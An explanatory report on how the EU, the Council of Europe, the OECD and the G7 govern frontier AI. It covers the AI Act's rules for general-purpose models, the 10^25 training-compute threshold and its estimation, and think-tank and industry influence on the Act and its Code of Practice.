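# Frontier AI governance in the EU, the Council of Europe, the OECD and the G7: the part played by think tanks and civil society, and what EU leadership would require

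## What can the EU, the Council of Europe, the OECD and the G7 each do about frontier AI?

Frontier AI is a policy term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. European states belong to four bodies that have written rules or commitments for these models: the European Union (EU), the Council of Europe, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Group of Seven (G7). Only the EU can give orders to the companies that develop them. Its AI Act is binding law, and since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine developers that break it. The Council of Europe has a treaty that would bind states, but it has not yet entered into force. The OECD and the G7 work through principles and a code of conduct, which are voluntary for governments and companies.

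### Frontier AI and the legal terms near it

Frontier AI has no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) describes two main approaches. The first defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that equals or beats the best models in existence. AI companies accepted this definition in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises from a 2024 summit in Seoul. The second approach is based on risk. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing such models, reserved the term for highly capable models that could plausibly pose severe risks to public safety.

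Under either approach, the models that count as frontier change over time. Today's leading model will be ordinary before long, and *Frontier AI Regulation* adds that a model can drop out of the category because society has become better at defending itself. More efficient algorithms also let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computing power. Some critics reject the term "frontier AI" because they think it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes and towards hypothetical ones.

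The AI Act does not use the word "frontier". Its category is the general-purpose AI model, which must show significant generality, competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and be suitable for building into many other products (European Commission, *Article 3*). The category excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before any market release. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier AI as the most capable subset of general-purpose AI. The Act places extra duties on nearly the same subset, which it describes as models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than a set amount of computing power.

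Those extra duties address systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the chain of products built on a model. The effect may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. A chatbot that misinforms one customer about a refund does not pose a systemic risk, but a model would if it could help many people make a biological weapon through any of the hundreds of products that run on it.

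The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model or has it developed and places it on the market under its own name, whether free or for money. If a bank runs its customer chat on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the model's provider. The Act applies even though OpenAI is American, because it covers any model that a company supplies commercially in the EU. Models that a company keeps to itself are a harder case. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Providers of models with systemic risk must still meet their obligations in such cases.

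### Four bodies and three councils

The EU's 27 member states have given its institutions the power to make law that applies directly to people and companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces some of them. Its AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, and the other three bodies have no equivalent office.

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU. According to the Council of Europe, it was founded in 1949, is based in Strasbourg and has 46 member states. These include all 27 EU states, the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. Its treaties include the European Convention on Human Rights, which its court interprets. It works by drafting treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them.

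The European Council and the Council of the EU are separate EU institutions with similar names. The European Council consists of the national leaders, who set the EU's general direction but do not pass laws. Its president, António Costa, called the leaders to Dublin on 13 November 2026 to discuss AI, as Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) reported beforehand. The Council of the EU consists of ministers from the national governments and passes laws jointly with the European Parliament. An organisation that wants to change an article of the AI Act has to persuade ministers in the Council of the EU or members of the Parliament. Neither the European Council nor the Council of Europe has a vote on the text.

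The OECD has 38 member countries, most of them rich, and 22 of them are in the EU. It gathers data, compares national policies and writes standards. Its 2019 AI Principles are a recommendation, so they put political pressure on governments but do not legally bind them. Even when OECD countries have signed a treaty, the organisation has little power to make them comply. For example, it cannot enforce its Anti-Bribery Convention, so members review one another's laws and practice and publish the results. The country under review cannot block publication (Infokava, *Ukraine joins the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, 2026).

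The G7 is looser still, with no founding treaty or permanent staff. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The presidency rotates each year. The group's main work on advanced AI, the Hiroshima process, began in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers, with a reporting framework that the OECD runs.

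The EU can compel AI companies to act, but most of the leading developers are based in the United States, and Europe's top developer, the French company Mistral, lags behind its American and Chinese competitors. The United States belongs to the G7 and the OECD, but neither can compel companies to do anything. China belongs to none of the four bodies.

### How the EU makes a law

The AI Act is a regulation. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *How does EU legislation come about* explains that a regulation is binding throughout the EU as it stands, whereas a directive sets a goal that each country must write into its own law.

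The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes how most EU laws are passed. The Commission sends a proposal to the Parliament and the Council of the EU. In the Council, national experts work through the technical details and ambassadors handle the politically sensitive points until the governments reach a common position. In the Parliament, the proposal goes to a committee, which appoints one member, the rapporteur, to draft the Parliament's version and speak for it. Each of the other political groups names a "shadow" rapporteur to follow the proposal. The law passes only if both institutions adopt the same text.

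They usually reach that text in trilogues, informal meetings between negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Most of the bargaining happens there, although the EU's treaties do not mention trilogues. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 973 of them between 2019 and 2024, when the institutions settled 86% of laws at the first of three possible readings. The negotiators work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the developing compromise. Trilogues are closed to the public, whereas Parliament's committees normally meet in the open, and the EU's court has pointed to the lack of detailed and uniform minutes. This matters to outside groups because trilogues produce the final wording but are the stage those groups can see least.

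The AI Act took three years to go through these steps. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). Negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session in which general-purpose AI was among the most disputed subjects. The Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it in May.

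### The AI Act in outline

Most of the Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses in areas like recruitment, education and law enforcement. A third class, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, carries disclosure duties, and everything else carries no specific obligations. General-purpose models fit this scheme poorly because each has many possible uses. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for them, which places duties on the model's provider.

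Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

A law can be in force before its duties apply, and duties can apply before anyone has the power to punish a breach. For frontier AI there are three dates to keep apart:

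- **1 August 2024:** the AI Act entered into force.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties.

For a year, providers had legal obligations that the Commission could not enforce with fines. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, require corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

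The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the timetable for other parts of the Act. It postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Summaries that give August 2026 as the date for the whole Act are out of date.

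### How a treaty takes effect

A treaty goes through more stages than an EU law, and states can stop at any of them. Governments first negotiate a text and adopt it. The foreign ministers of the Council of Europe's 46 member states adopted its Framework Convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in May 2024, as TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported. States then sign the treaty to signal that they intend to join. A state is bound only once it has ratified the treaty, usually after a vote in its parliament, and the treaty is in force.

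The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe (Council of Europe, 2024). It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January, for example, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories to the convention and only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU counts towards the five ratifications needed for entry into force, but it is not a member state of the Council of Europe,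 so at least four more are needed, including at least three from member states. Fifteen member states have signed in their own names. The Council of Europe counts all the G7 countries as signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are included only because the EU signed.

Each state that joins the treaty must set up its own independent oversight and report to a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of those states, within two years and periodically after that. Ratification would not give the Council of Europe an equivalent of the AI Office, and the treaty does not provide for fines. The EU has declared that it will use the AI Act to carry out the treaty for private companies operating in the EU.

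### The outside groups

Companies, think tanks and civil society organisations lobby all four bodies. Think tanks research and recommend policy, while civil society organisations are non-profits independent of government and business. The two labels overlap, and a group's aims are a better guide to what it will ask for than its label.

Safety-focused institutes worry most that the most capable models will cause large-scale harm, through misuse for weapons or cyberattacks or because their developers cannot control them. These institutes include The Future Society, the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and CeSIA (both French), Pour Demain (Swiss) and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels. Their demands tend to concern the model and its developer. In 2024 CFG's *The EU AI Act* described the law as "a solid start" but objected that companies would largely check their own models.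 It called for compulsory outside evaluation before developers build the next generation of models and again before they release them, and for far more technical staff at the AI Office.

Rights groups focus on the people on whom governments and companies use AI. They include AlgorithmWatch, Access Now, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations. They usually work on surveillance, discrimination and the right to challenge a decision, and a simple system in a welfare office can matter more to them than a frontier model. Gstrein and colleagues cite EDRi among the critics who thought the original AI Act proposal treated AI too much as a matter of product safety and too little as one of fundamental rights. The concerns of rights groups partly overlap with those of safety institutes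 such as CFG, which also asked for bans on autonomous killer drones and on automated decisions about migration.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl are lobbying watchdogs that study who meets officials, how often, and what companies get from it. They may object to a rule because industry had too much influence over its drafting, whatever the rule requires. General policy institutes such as CEPS and Bruegel, both in Brussels, cover AI alongside trade, finance and energy. They are more likely to ask what a rule costs, whether it fits with other EU law and how it affects European competitiveness. They have no common position on how strict the rules should be.

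All these groups can publish, brief officials and talk to the press, but their formal rights are narrower. In the EU they can answer public consultations and apply to join the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one for non-commercial and one for commercial members. Individuals and organisations can also complain to the authorities about AI systems that break the Act's newest ban, on tools for making non-consensual sexual images (*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, The Brussels Times, 2026). At the Council of Europe, by its own count, 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry took part in developing the treaty as observers, who may speak or submit text but have no vote. The OECD consults standing advisory bodies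 for business, trade unions and civil society. Around each G7 summit, "engagement groups" such as Civil7 and Think7 send recommendations to the leaders, who don't have to reply.

| Body | Main instrument | Binding? | Who checks compliance | Formal way in for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act (2024) | Yes, on companies that supply models or systems in the EU | AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other AI systems | Public consultations, Advisory Forum, complaints about AI systems |
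| Council of Europe | Framework Convention (2024) | Only on parties that ratify, and not yet in force | Each party's own oversight body; Conference of the Parties reviews reports | Observer status during drafting; public hearings once the Conference meets |
| OECD | AI Principles (2019) | No | No enforcer; OECD staff and committees track national policies | Advisory bodies for business, trade unions and civil society |
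| G7 | Hiroshima process code of conduct (2023) | No | No enforcer; companies may report on themselves through the OECD | Engagement groups such as Civil7 and Think7 |

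## How did general-purpose AI come under the EU AI Act?

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It would have regulated each AI system by its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specified. Software sold to rank job applicants would be high-risk, so its provider would have to test and document it. A language model that could rank applicants, write adverts and translate letters had no single intended purpose. If a start-up turned that model into a recruitment tool, the start-up, not the model's developer, would carry all the legal duties.

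### The first attempts to cover general-purpose AI

Slovenia added general-purpose AI to the draft while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU in late 2021. Its new Article 52a mostly confirmed that these systems fell outside the law until somebody gave them a purpose that the law covered. France took over the presidency in January 2022 and considered moving the provision to a new Article 4a.

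In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* proposed putting duties on the developers instead. The paper defined a general-purpose AI system as one that can perform generally applicable functions, such as recognising images, answering questions or translating, and can have multiple intended and unintended purposes. A system that spots skin cancer has one intended purpose, one that also spots potholes has two, and general-purpose systems can have many more. The definition was broad because it set no minimum number of tasks or level of skill. The paper's examples ranged from the language model GPT-3 to AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II.

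The Future of Life Institute took part of its case from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI. ALLAI had warned that leaving developers out of the Act would put the whole burden on the companies that build on their models. Small firms might find compliance too expensive, or even impossible, because they can't see inside a model someone else trained. The institute added that a single flaw could spread to hundreds of products. Researchers had found anti-Muslim bias in one general-purpose system, for example, and that bias could reach news articles and teaching materials. These systems also surprised their developers. GPT-3 was trained to process natural language, yet it learned to write simple computer programs. And because software moves into new fields much faster than the EU can pass laws, the institute wanted general-purpose systems covered by default.

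It proposed adding the definition to Article 3 and creating Articles 4a, 4b and 4c. Article 4a would require providers to meet the high-risk rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk rules "to the fullest extent possible". Providers would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, give users safety information, keep looking for new risks and register their systems in an EU database. Under Article 4b, an independent certifier would help to check each system before it went on sale. Under Article 4c, the original developer would be the provider by default, and a company that adapted the system could also become one.

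The Council of the EU adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position would have applied the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses, but left the details to a later Commission act. It would also have exempted any provider that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions. In its recommendations for the trilogues, the Future of Life Institute (2023) objected that the largest companies could escape regulation just by declaring that nobody should use their systems for high-risk purposes. It also asked for a new EU agency, an AI Office, that would consult civil society.

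ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and the Parliament's position of June 2023 was the first version of the Act to take full account of it, according to Gstrein and colleagues. Its Article 28b covered "foundation models", the term then used for large models on which others build. It would have required every provider, whether of a small open-source model or of GPT-4, to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to involve independent experts in testing. Providers would also have had to check their training data for bias, limit energy use, write documentation for companies building on the model, and register it.

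### A proposal for three tiers

The Future Society wanted the duties to grow with the risk. Its *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (September 2023) identified seven challenges from general-purpose AI, including misuse and the concentration of power. It criticised most definitions for confusing models with the products built on them, and proposed three tiers that separated the two.

The lowest tier covered generative AI systems, the products used to produce text or images. The Future Society counted more than 400 providers of these and gave them the fewest duties. The middle tier, Type-I, covered ordinary general-purpose models, whose roughly 14 providers would have to meet a larger subset of the requirements. The top tier, Type-II, covered cutting-edge models, whose roughly ten providers would have to meet every requirement. Six companies appeared in both model tiers, so the rules for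 models would have reached about 18 companies.

The blueprint separated the tiers by the generality of a model's capabilities, which The Future Society thought predicted its risk quite well. Generality is hard to measure, so the blueprint used as a stand-in training compute, the number of calculations a computer performs while training the model. Developers know this number, and they can predict it before training starts because computing power is one of their main costs. The Future Society meant the measure to be used only until somebody found a better one.

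### Executives and three governments object

By then industry had organised against the Parliament's text. In an open letter of 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault, Heineken and Airbus, warned that the text would damage Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. They argued that heavy rules on foundation models, regardless of use, would bring disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw from European AI. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert regulator that could adapt them. Many of the signatories ran companies that mostly buy models or build on them, the kind of company that the Future of Life Institute had expected to benefit from duties on developers.

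France, Germany and Italy raised a similar objection in November 2023, when trilogue negotiators were already discussing tiers. In a joint paper, they argued that the law should regulate uses of AI because the risks lie in how people apply it, not in the technology itself. They opposed what they called untested norms for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing what each model can do and where it fails, with no penalties at first. The three governments also wanted Europe to be able to compete, and two of them had national developers to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

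The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo written just before the final trilogue, tested the argument about cost. It estimated what a developer would pay for extra testing, outside evaluation, documentation and quality management under Article 28b, the strictest text under negotiation. For a model the size of GPT-4, compliance would cost 0.22% of an investment of about €457 million. For a model trained with about a twentieth as much computing power, it would cost 1.34% of €61 million. The staffing assumptions were cautious, with five extra people working for three months at San Francisco salaries.

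The percentages look small partly because the memo counted the full price of the chips as investment in a single model, although a developer can reuse them for the next one. That choice makes little difference, because the smaller model's compliance bill of about €820,000 would still be only 2% of the assumed labour costs. But The Future Society took those labour costs from OpenAI's accounts. A start-up with a tenth of that payroll and the same bill would spend the equivalent of 20% of its payroll on compliance. The memo is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that Article 28b would cripple the largest developers than against the worry about small European ones.

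### Two tiers and a number

The December 2023 deal kept binding duties but made most of them lighter than those in Article 28b. Only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks. Free and open-source models are exempt from most documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations).

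The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out how the presumption works. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the threshold or will meet it. The provider can argue that, even so, the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model is as capable as the leading ones or has as much impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after the Act's scientific panel sends it an alert.

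The calculation itself is short. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, explain the usual estimate. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives:

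training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

This is below the line, so the law does not presume systemic risk. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same training data is above it:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations at about 111 billion parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the same method of estimation gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is close to the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed count, a difference of about 6%.

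Many recent models consist of specialised parts and use only a few of them at a time. The compute estimate includes only the parameters that are active for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters per token, its total would be 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

Regulators can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the training time. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of top speed, that cluster would reach 10^25 operations in about 18 days. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, the size that Elon Musk's xAI reached in July 2024, would take less than three days.

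Computing power also helps to determine whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The Act gives no operation count for this, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. Under the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that many operations. The guidelines are not legally binding, and they allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with more than 10^23 operations only to transcribe speech could lack the generality that the Act requires.

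### How close the law came to the proposals

| Question | Proposal | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover general-purpose AI? | Future of Life Institute: yes, by default and with one set of duties | Yes, with light duties for most models |
| How many tiers? | The Future Society: three, the lowest for generative products | Two for models; separate disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
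| What puts a model in the top tier? | The Future Society: general capabilities, estimated from training compute | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Who must assess risks? | Future of Life Institute: every provider | Only providers of models with systemic risk |
| Does an outsider check the model before release? | Future of Life Institute: yes, an independent certifier | No; providers carry out or arrange their own evaluations |
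| Who is responsible for an adapted model? | Future of Life Institute: the developer, and sometimes the adapter too | The adapter becomes a provider only after a very large modification |
| Who supervises? | Future of Life Institute: a new EU agency | The AI Office, which is part of the Commission |

The law most closely matches The Future Society's blueprint, in its tiers and its use of compute. But it set the threshold at 10^25 operations, higher than the think tank wanted. In its December memo, The Future Society called for stricter rules from 10^24 operations, a level that six companies had reached. It counted only two above 10^25, OpenAI and, subject to confirmation, the American start-up Inflection. France, Germany and Italy also got part of what they wanted, because providers can follow a voluntary code of practice. However, the duties underlying the code are binding, and the Commission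 can fine providers that breach them.

None of this shows that the proposals caused the result. Before the Future of Life Institute published its articles, the Slovenian presidency had raised general-purpose AI and ALLAI had argued for including it. The institute noted that Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, had suggested a version of its definition in a draft opinion. The Parliament adopted Article 28b three months before The Future Society published its tiers. ChatGPT gave all the negotiators a reason to act, whether or not they had read the proposals. Establishing influence would require drafts, meeting records or the negotiators' own accounts.

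### Is training compute a good measure?

The main defence of the threshold is practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny. It correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. It also rises with spending, so a threshold mostly applies to companies that can afford to comply. On this view, high training compute is a reason to examine a model, not proof that it is dangerous.

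The correlation has weakened since then. Lennart Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study, in which Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a growing share of progress comes from outside the long initial training run. Some models improve by using more computing power on each answer, which the training total does not include. Others improve through brief further training. In one case they examine, a round of training on people's preferences used about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the number used to train the original model. That round brought only a small overall gain, but they warn that such techniques can greatly strengthen particular skills, including ones relevant to systemic risk.

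This creates a gap for companies that adapt other developers' models. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that taught it to reason, or a quarter of the compute used before that stage. A company that did the same to another developer's model could give it strong reasoning skills and stay below the threshold. The Commission could still designate the result as a systemic-risk model, but it would first have to know about it.

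Developers and regulators can also disagree about what to count. The Act's recital 111 includes the generation of synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another. Erben and colleagues would generally leave it out, because it is hard to tell which model wrote a given text. They would also leave out failed experiments. The hardware and parameter methods can differ by up to a factor of two when some information is missing, which could determine whether a model near the threshold falls above or below it. They therefore recommend that providers report both estimates. Checking those reports against cloud companies' records would be harder, since it is unclear whether the Act gives regulators access to them.

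CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, warns more broadly in *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* that a regime based on compute could lock in particular technologies and business models without reliably capturing risk. Classifying models by what they can do would avoid some of these problems, and experts working for the Commission have tried to design a way to do it. A study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests, into a few scores and using them to find models with high-impact capabilities. For the lower boundary, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose comparing models with human performance on tests in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and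 expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

Tests like these measure what the Act is about, but nobody can run them on a finished model until training ends, so compute gives the AI Office earlier warning. Compute can determine which providers must notify the Commission, and tests can then determine whether their models stay in the top tier. The Act already allows this, because providers can contest the presumption.

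The level of the compute threshold is a separate dispute. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. At that rate, the largest training runs grow 16- to 25-fold in two years, so a threshold set near the frontier in 2023 soon covers models well behind it. Their projections of how many models would exceed the 10^25 threshold between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to plan with, but even its lower end exceeds the 10 to 20 leading models they think regulators should focus on. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year.

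More efficient training, by contrast, is a reason to lower the compute threshold, because a fixed threshold then misses increasingly capable models, and a higher one misses more. If the purpose is to monitor the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as they advance. But it should fall if the purpose is to cover every model that could, say, help someone make a biological weapon, because a model does not lose that ability when a better one appears. The Act's wording favours the first purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The second is closer to what most people would understand by systemic risk.

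CFG, publishing under its earlier name ICFG, proposed that the Commission add a third tier for the next generations of models, with a higher compute threshold and requirements to limit the development of dangerous capabilities. The duties for models already covered would not change.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist prominent in AI safety, also supported a revision. A threshold of 10^26 would remove the extra duties from the 400-billion-parameter model in the example above, unless the Commission designated it.

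The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the whole Act by adopting a delegated act, a type of secondary law. *Article 51* requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing a report on an internal note. Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Digital Omnibus left the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models unchanged (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*).

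## Who wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and what does it require?

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code of Practice between September 2024 and July 2025. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, public bodies and civil society organisations could comment on the drafts, but only the companies that develop models had their own workshops with the experts throughout the drafting. The finished Code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose AI models. The chapter on safety and security, by far the longest, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

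### Why the Act left the details to a code

The AI Act states providers' duties briefly, in Article 53 for all general-purpose models and in Article 55 for those with systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers, among other things, to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It does not name specific tests, set a limit on acceptable risk or set a deadline in days for reporting incidents.

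In EU product law, technical standards usually supply these details, and regulators presume that a company complies if it follows the official standard. No such standard existed for general-purpose models when the duties began to apply in August 2025. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a tool to help companies comply while outside bodies develop the standards.

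Article 56 made the AI Office responsible for getting a code written by 2 May 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while others must satisfy the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. If no adequate code had been ready by August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules instead.

The same article lets the AI Office invite all providers of general-purpose models to take part in drawing up a code. Civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process", which does not guarantee them an equal role.

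### Thirteen experts, three drafts and a missed deadline

The AI Office invited applications on 30 July 2024 and held the first plenary online on 30 September, with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Office split the work among four groups. One handled transparency and copyright, and the other three handled systemic risk: how to identify and assess it, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it. The 13 experts served as the groups' chairs and vice-chairs.

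Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. Some of the vice-chairs worked at institutes that study AI policy. Markus Anderljung, who was first author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, and Daniel Privitera led the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank. Although they served as individuals, they helped write the code, a more direct role than sending proposals to negotiators.

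The chairs published drafts in November 2024, on 19 December 2024 and on 11 March 2025. Participants discussed each draft in online meetings and could comment in writing, normally within two weeks. Representatives of the member states followed the work through the AI Board, which advises the Commission on the Act.

The 2 May deadline passed without a final text, as The EU AI Act Newsletter noted. A few days earlier, a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that the US mission to the EU had written to object to the Code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The mission reportedly called the Code too burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. American companies did not withdraw, and an AI Office official described them as still "very proactive" in the drafting. The final text came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply, and the Commission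 and the AI Board judged it adequate on 1 August.

### Unequal access to the drafters

On 30 April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final version, the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation of the process. They had interviewed participants, several of them anonymously, and analysed lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* concluded that the largest technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on and used them to weaken the Code.

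The model developers' main advantage was their access to the provider workshops. The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, but it invited only the developers to these meetings with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited. Mistral was also invited. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and participants told the investigators that they never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

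Everyone else relied on working group meetings and crowded plenaries. Participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online tool where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said they could only react to speakers with emojis. In its description of the process, the Commission had promised that participants could comment during the meetings as well as in writing.

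Upvoting favours groups that can organise votes, which was hard for those that did not know who else was attending. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

The timetable also made participation difficult. Participants sometimes had to request a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. The third draft arrived almost a month late and without notice. Many civil society organisations had one or two people following the entire process, so short deadlines were harder for them to meet than for a company with a large policy team.

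These groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. They got one after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Providers had their first workshop on 23 October 2024, before the first draft, and the Commission's timetable shows their fourth round in late March 2025.

Google complained of the opposite imbalance in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the numbers. If 15 American companies were nearly half of the invited providers, there were a little over 30 providers among almost 400 organisations. But participants have little influence in a plenary where hundreds of them are muted, and Google also had access to the smaller meetings.

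The European Commission said it held those meetings because the providers were the Code's "main addressees". They would have to carry out the measures, and they knew better than most participants which tests and safeguards were feasible. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, the Swiss think tank, said one could see the arrangement as a compromise, since the AI Office had included civil society without being obliged to and had given providers direct access in return. These reasons justify holding the meetings, but they don't explain why the other participants got no minutes or had to wait until the spring for a workshop.

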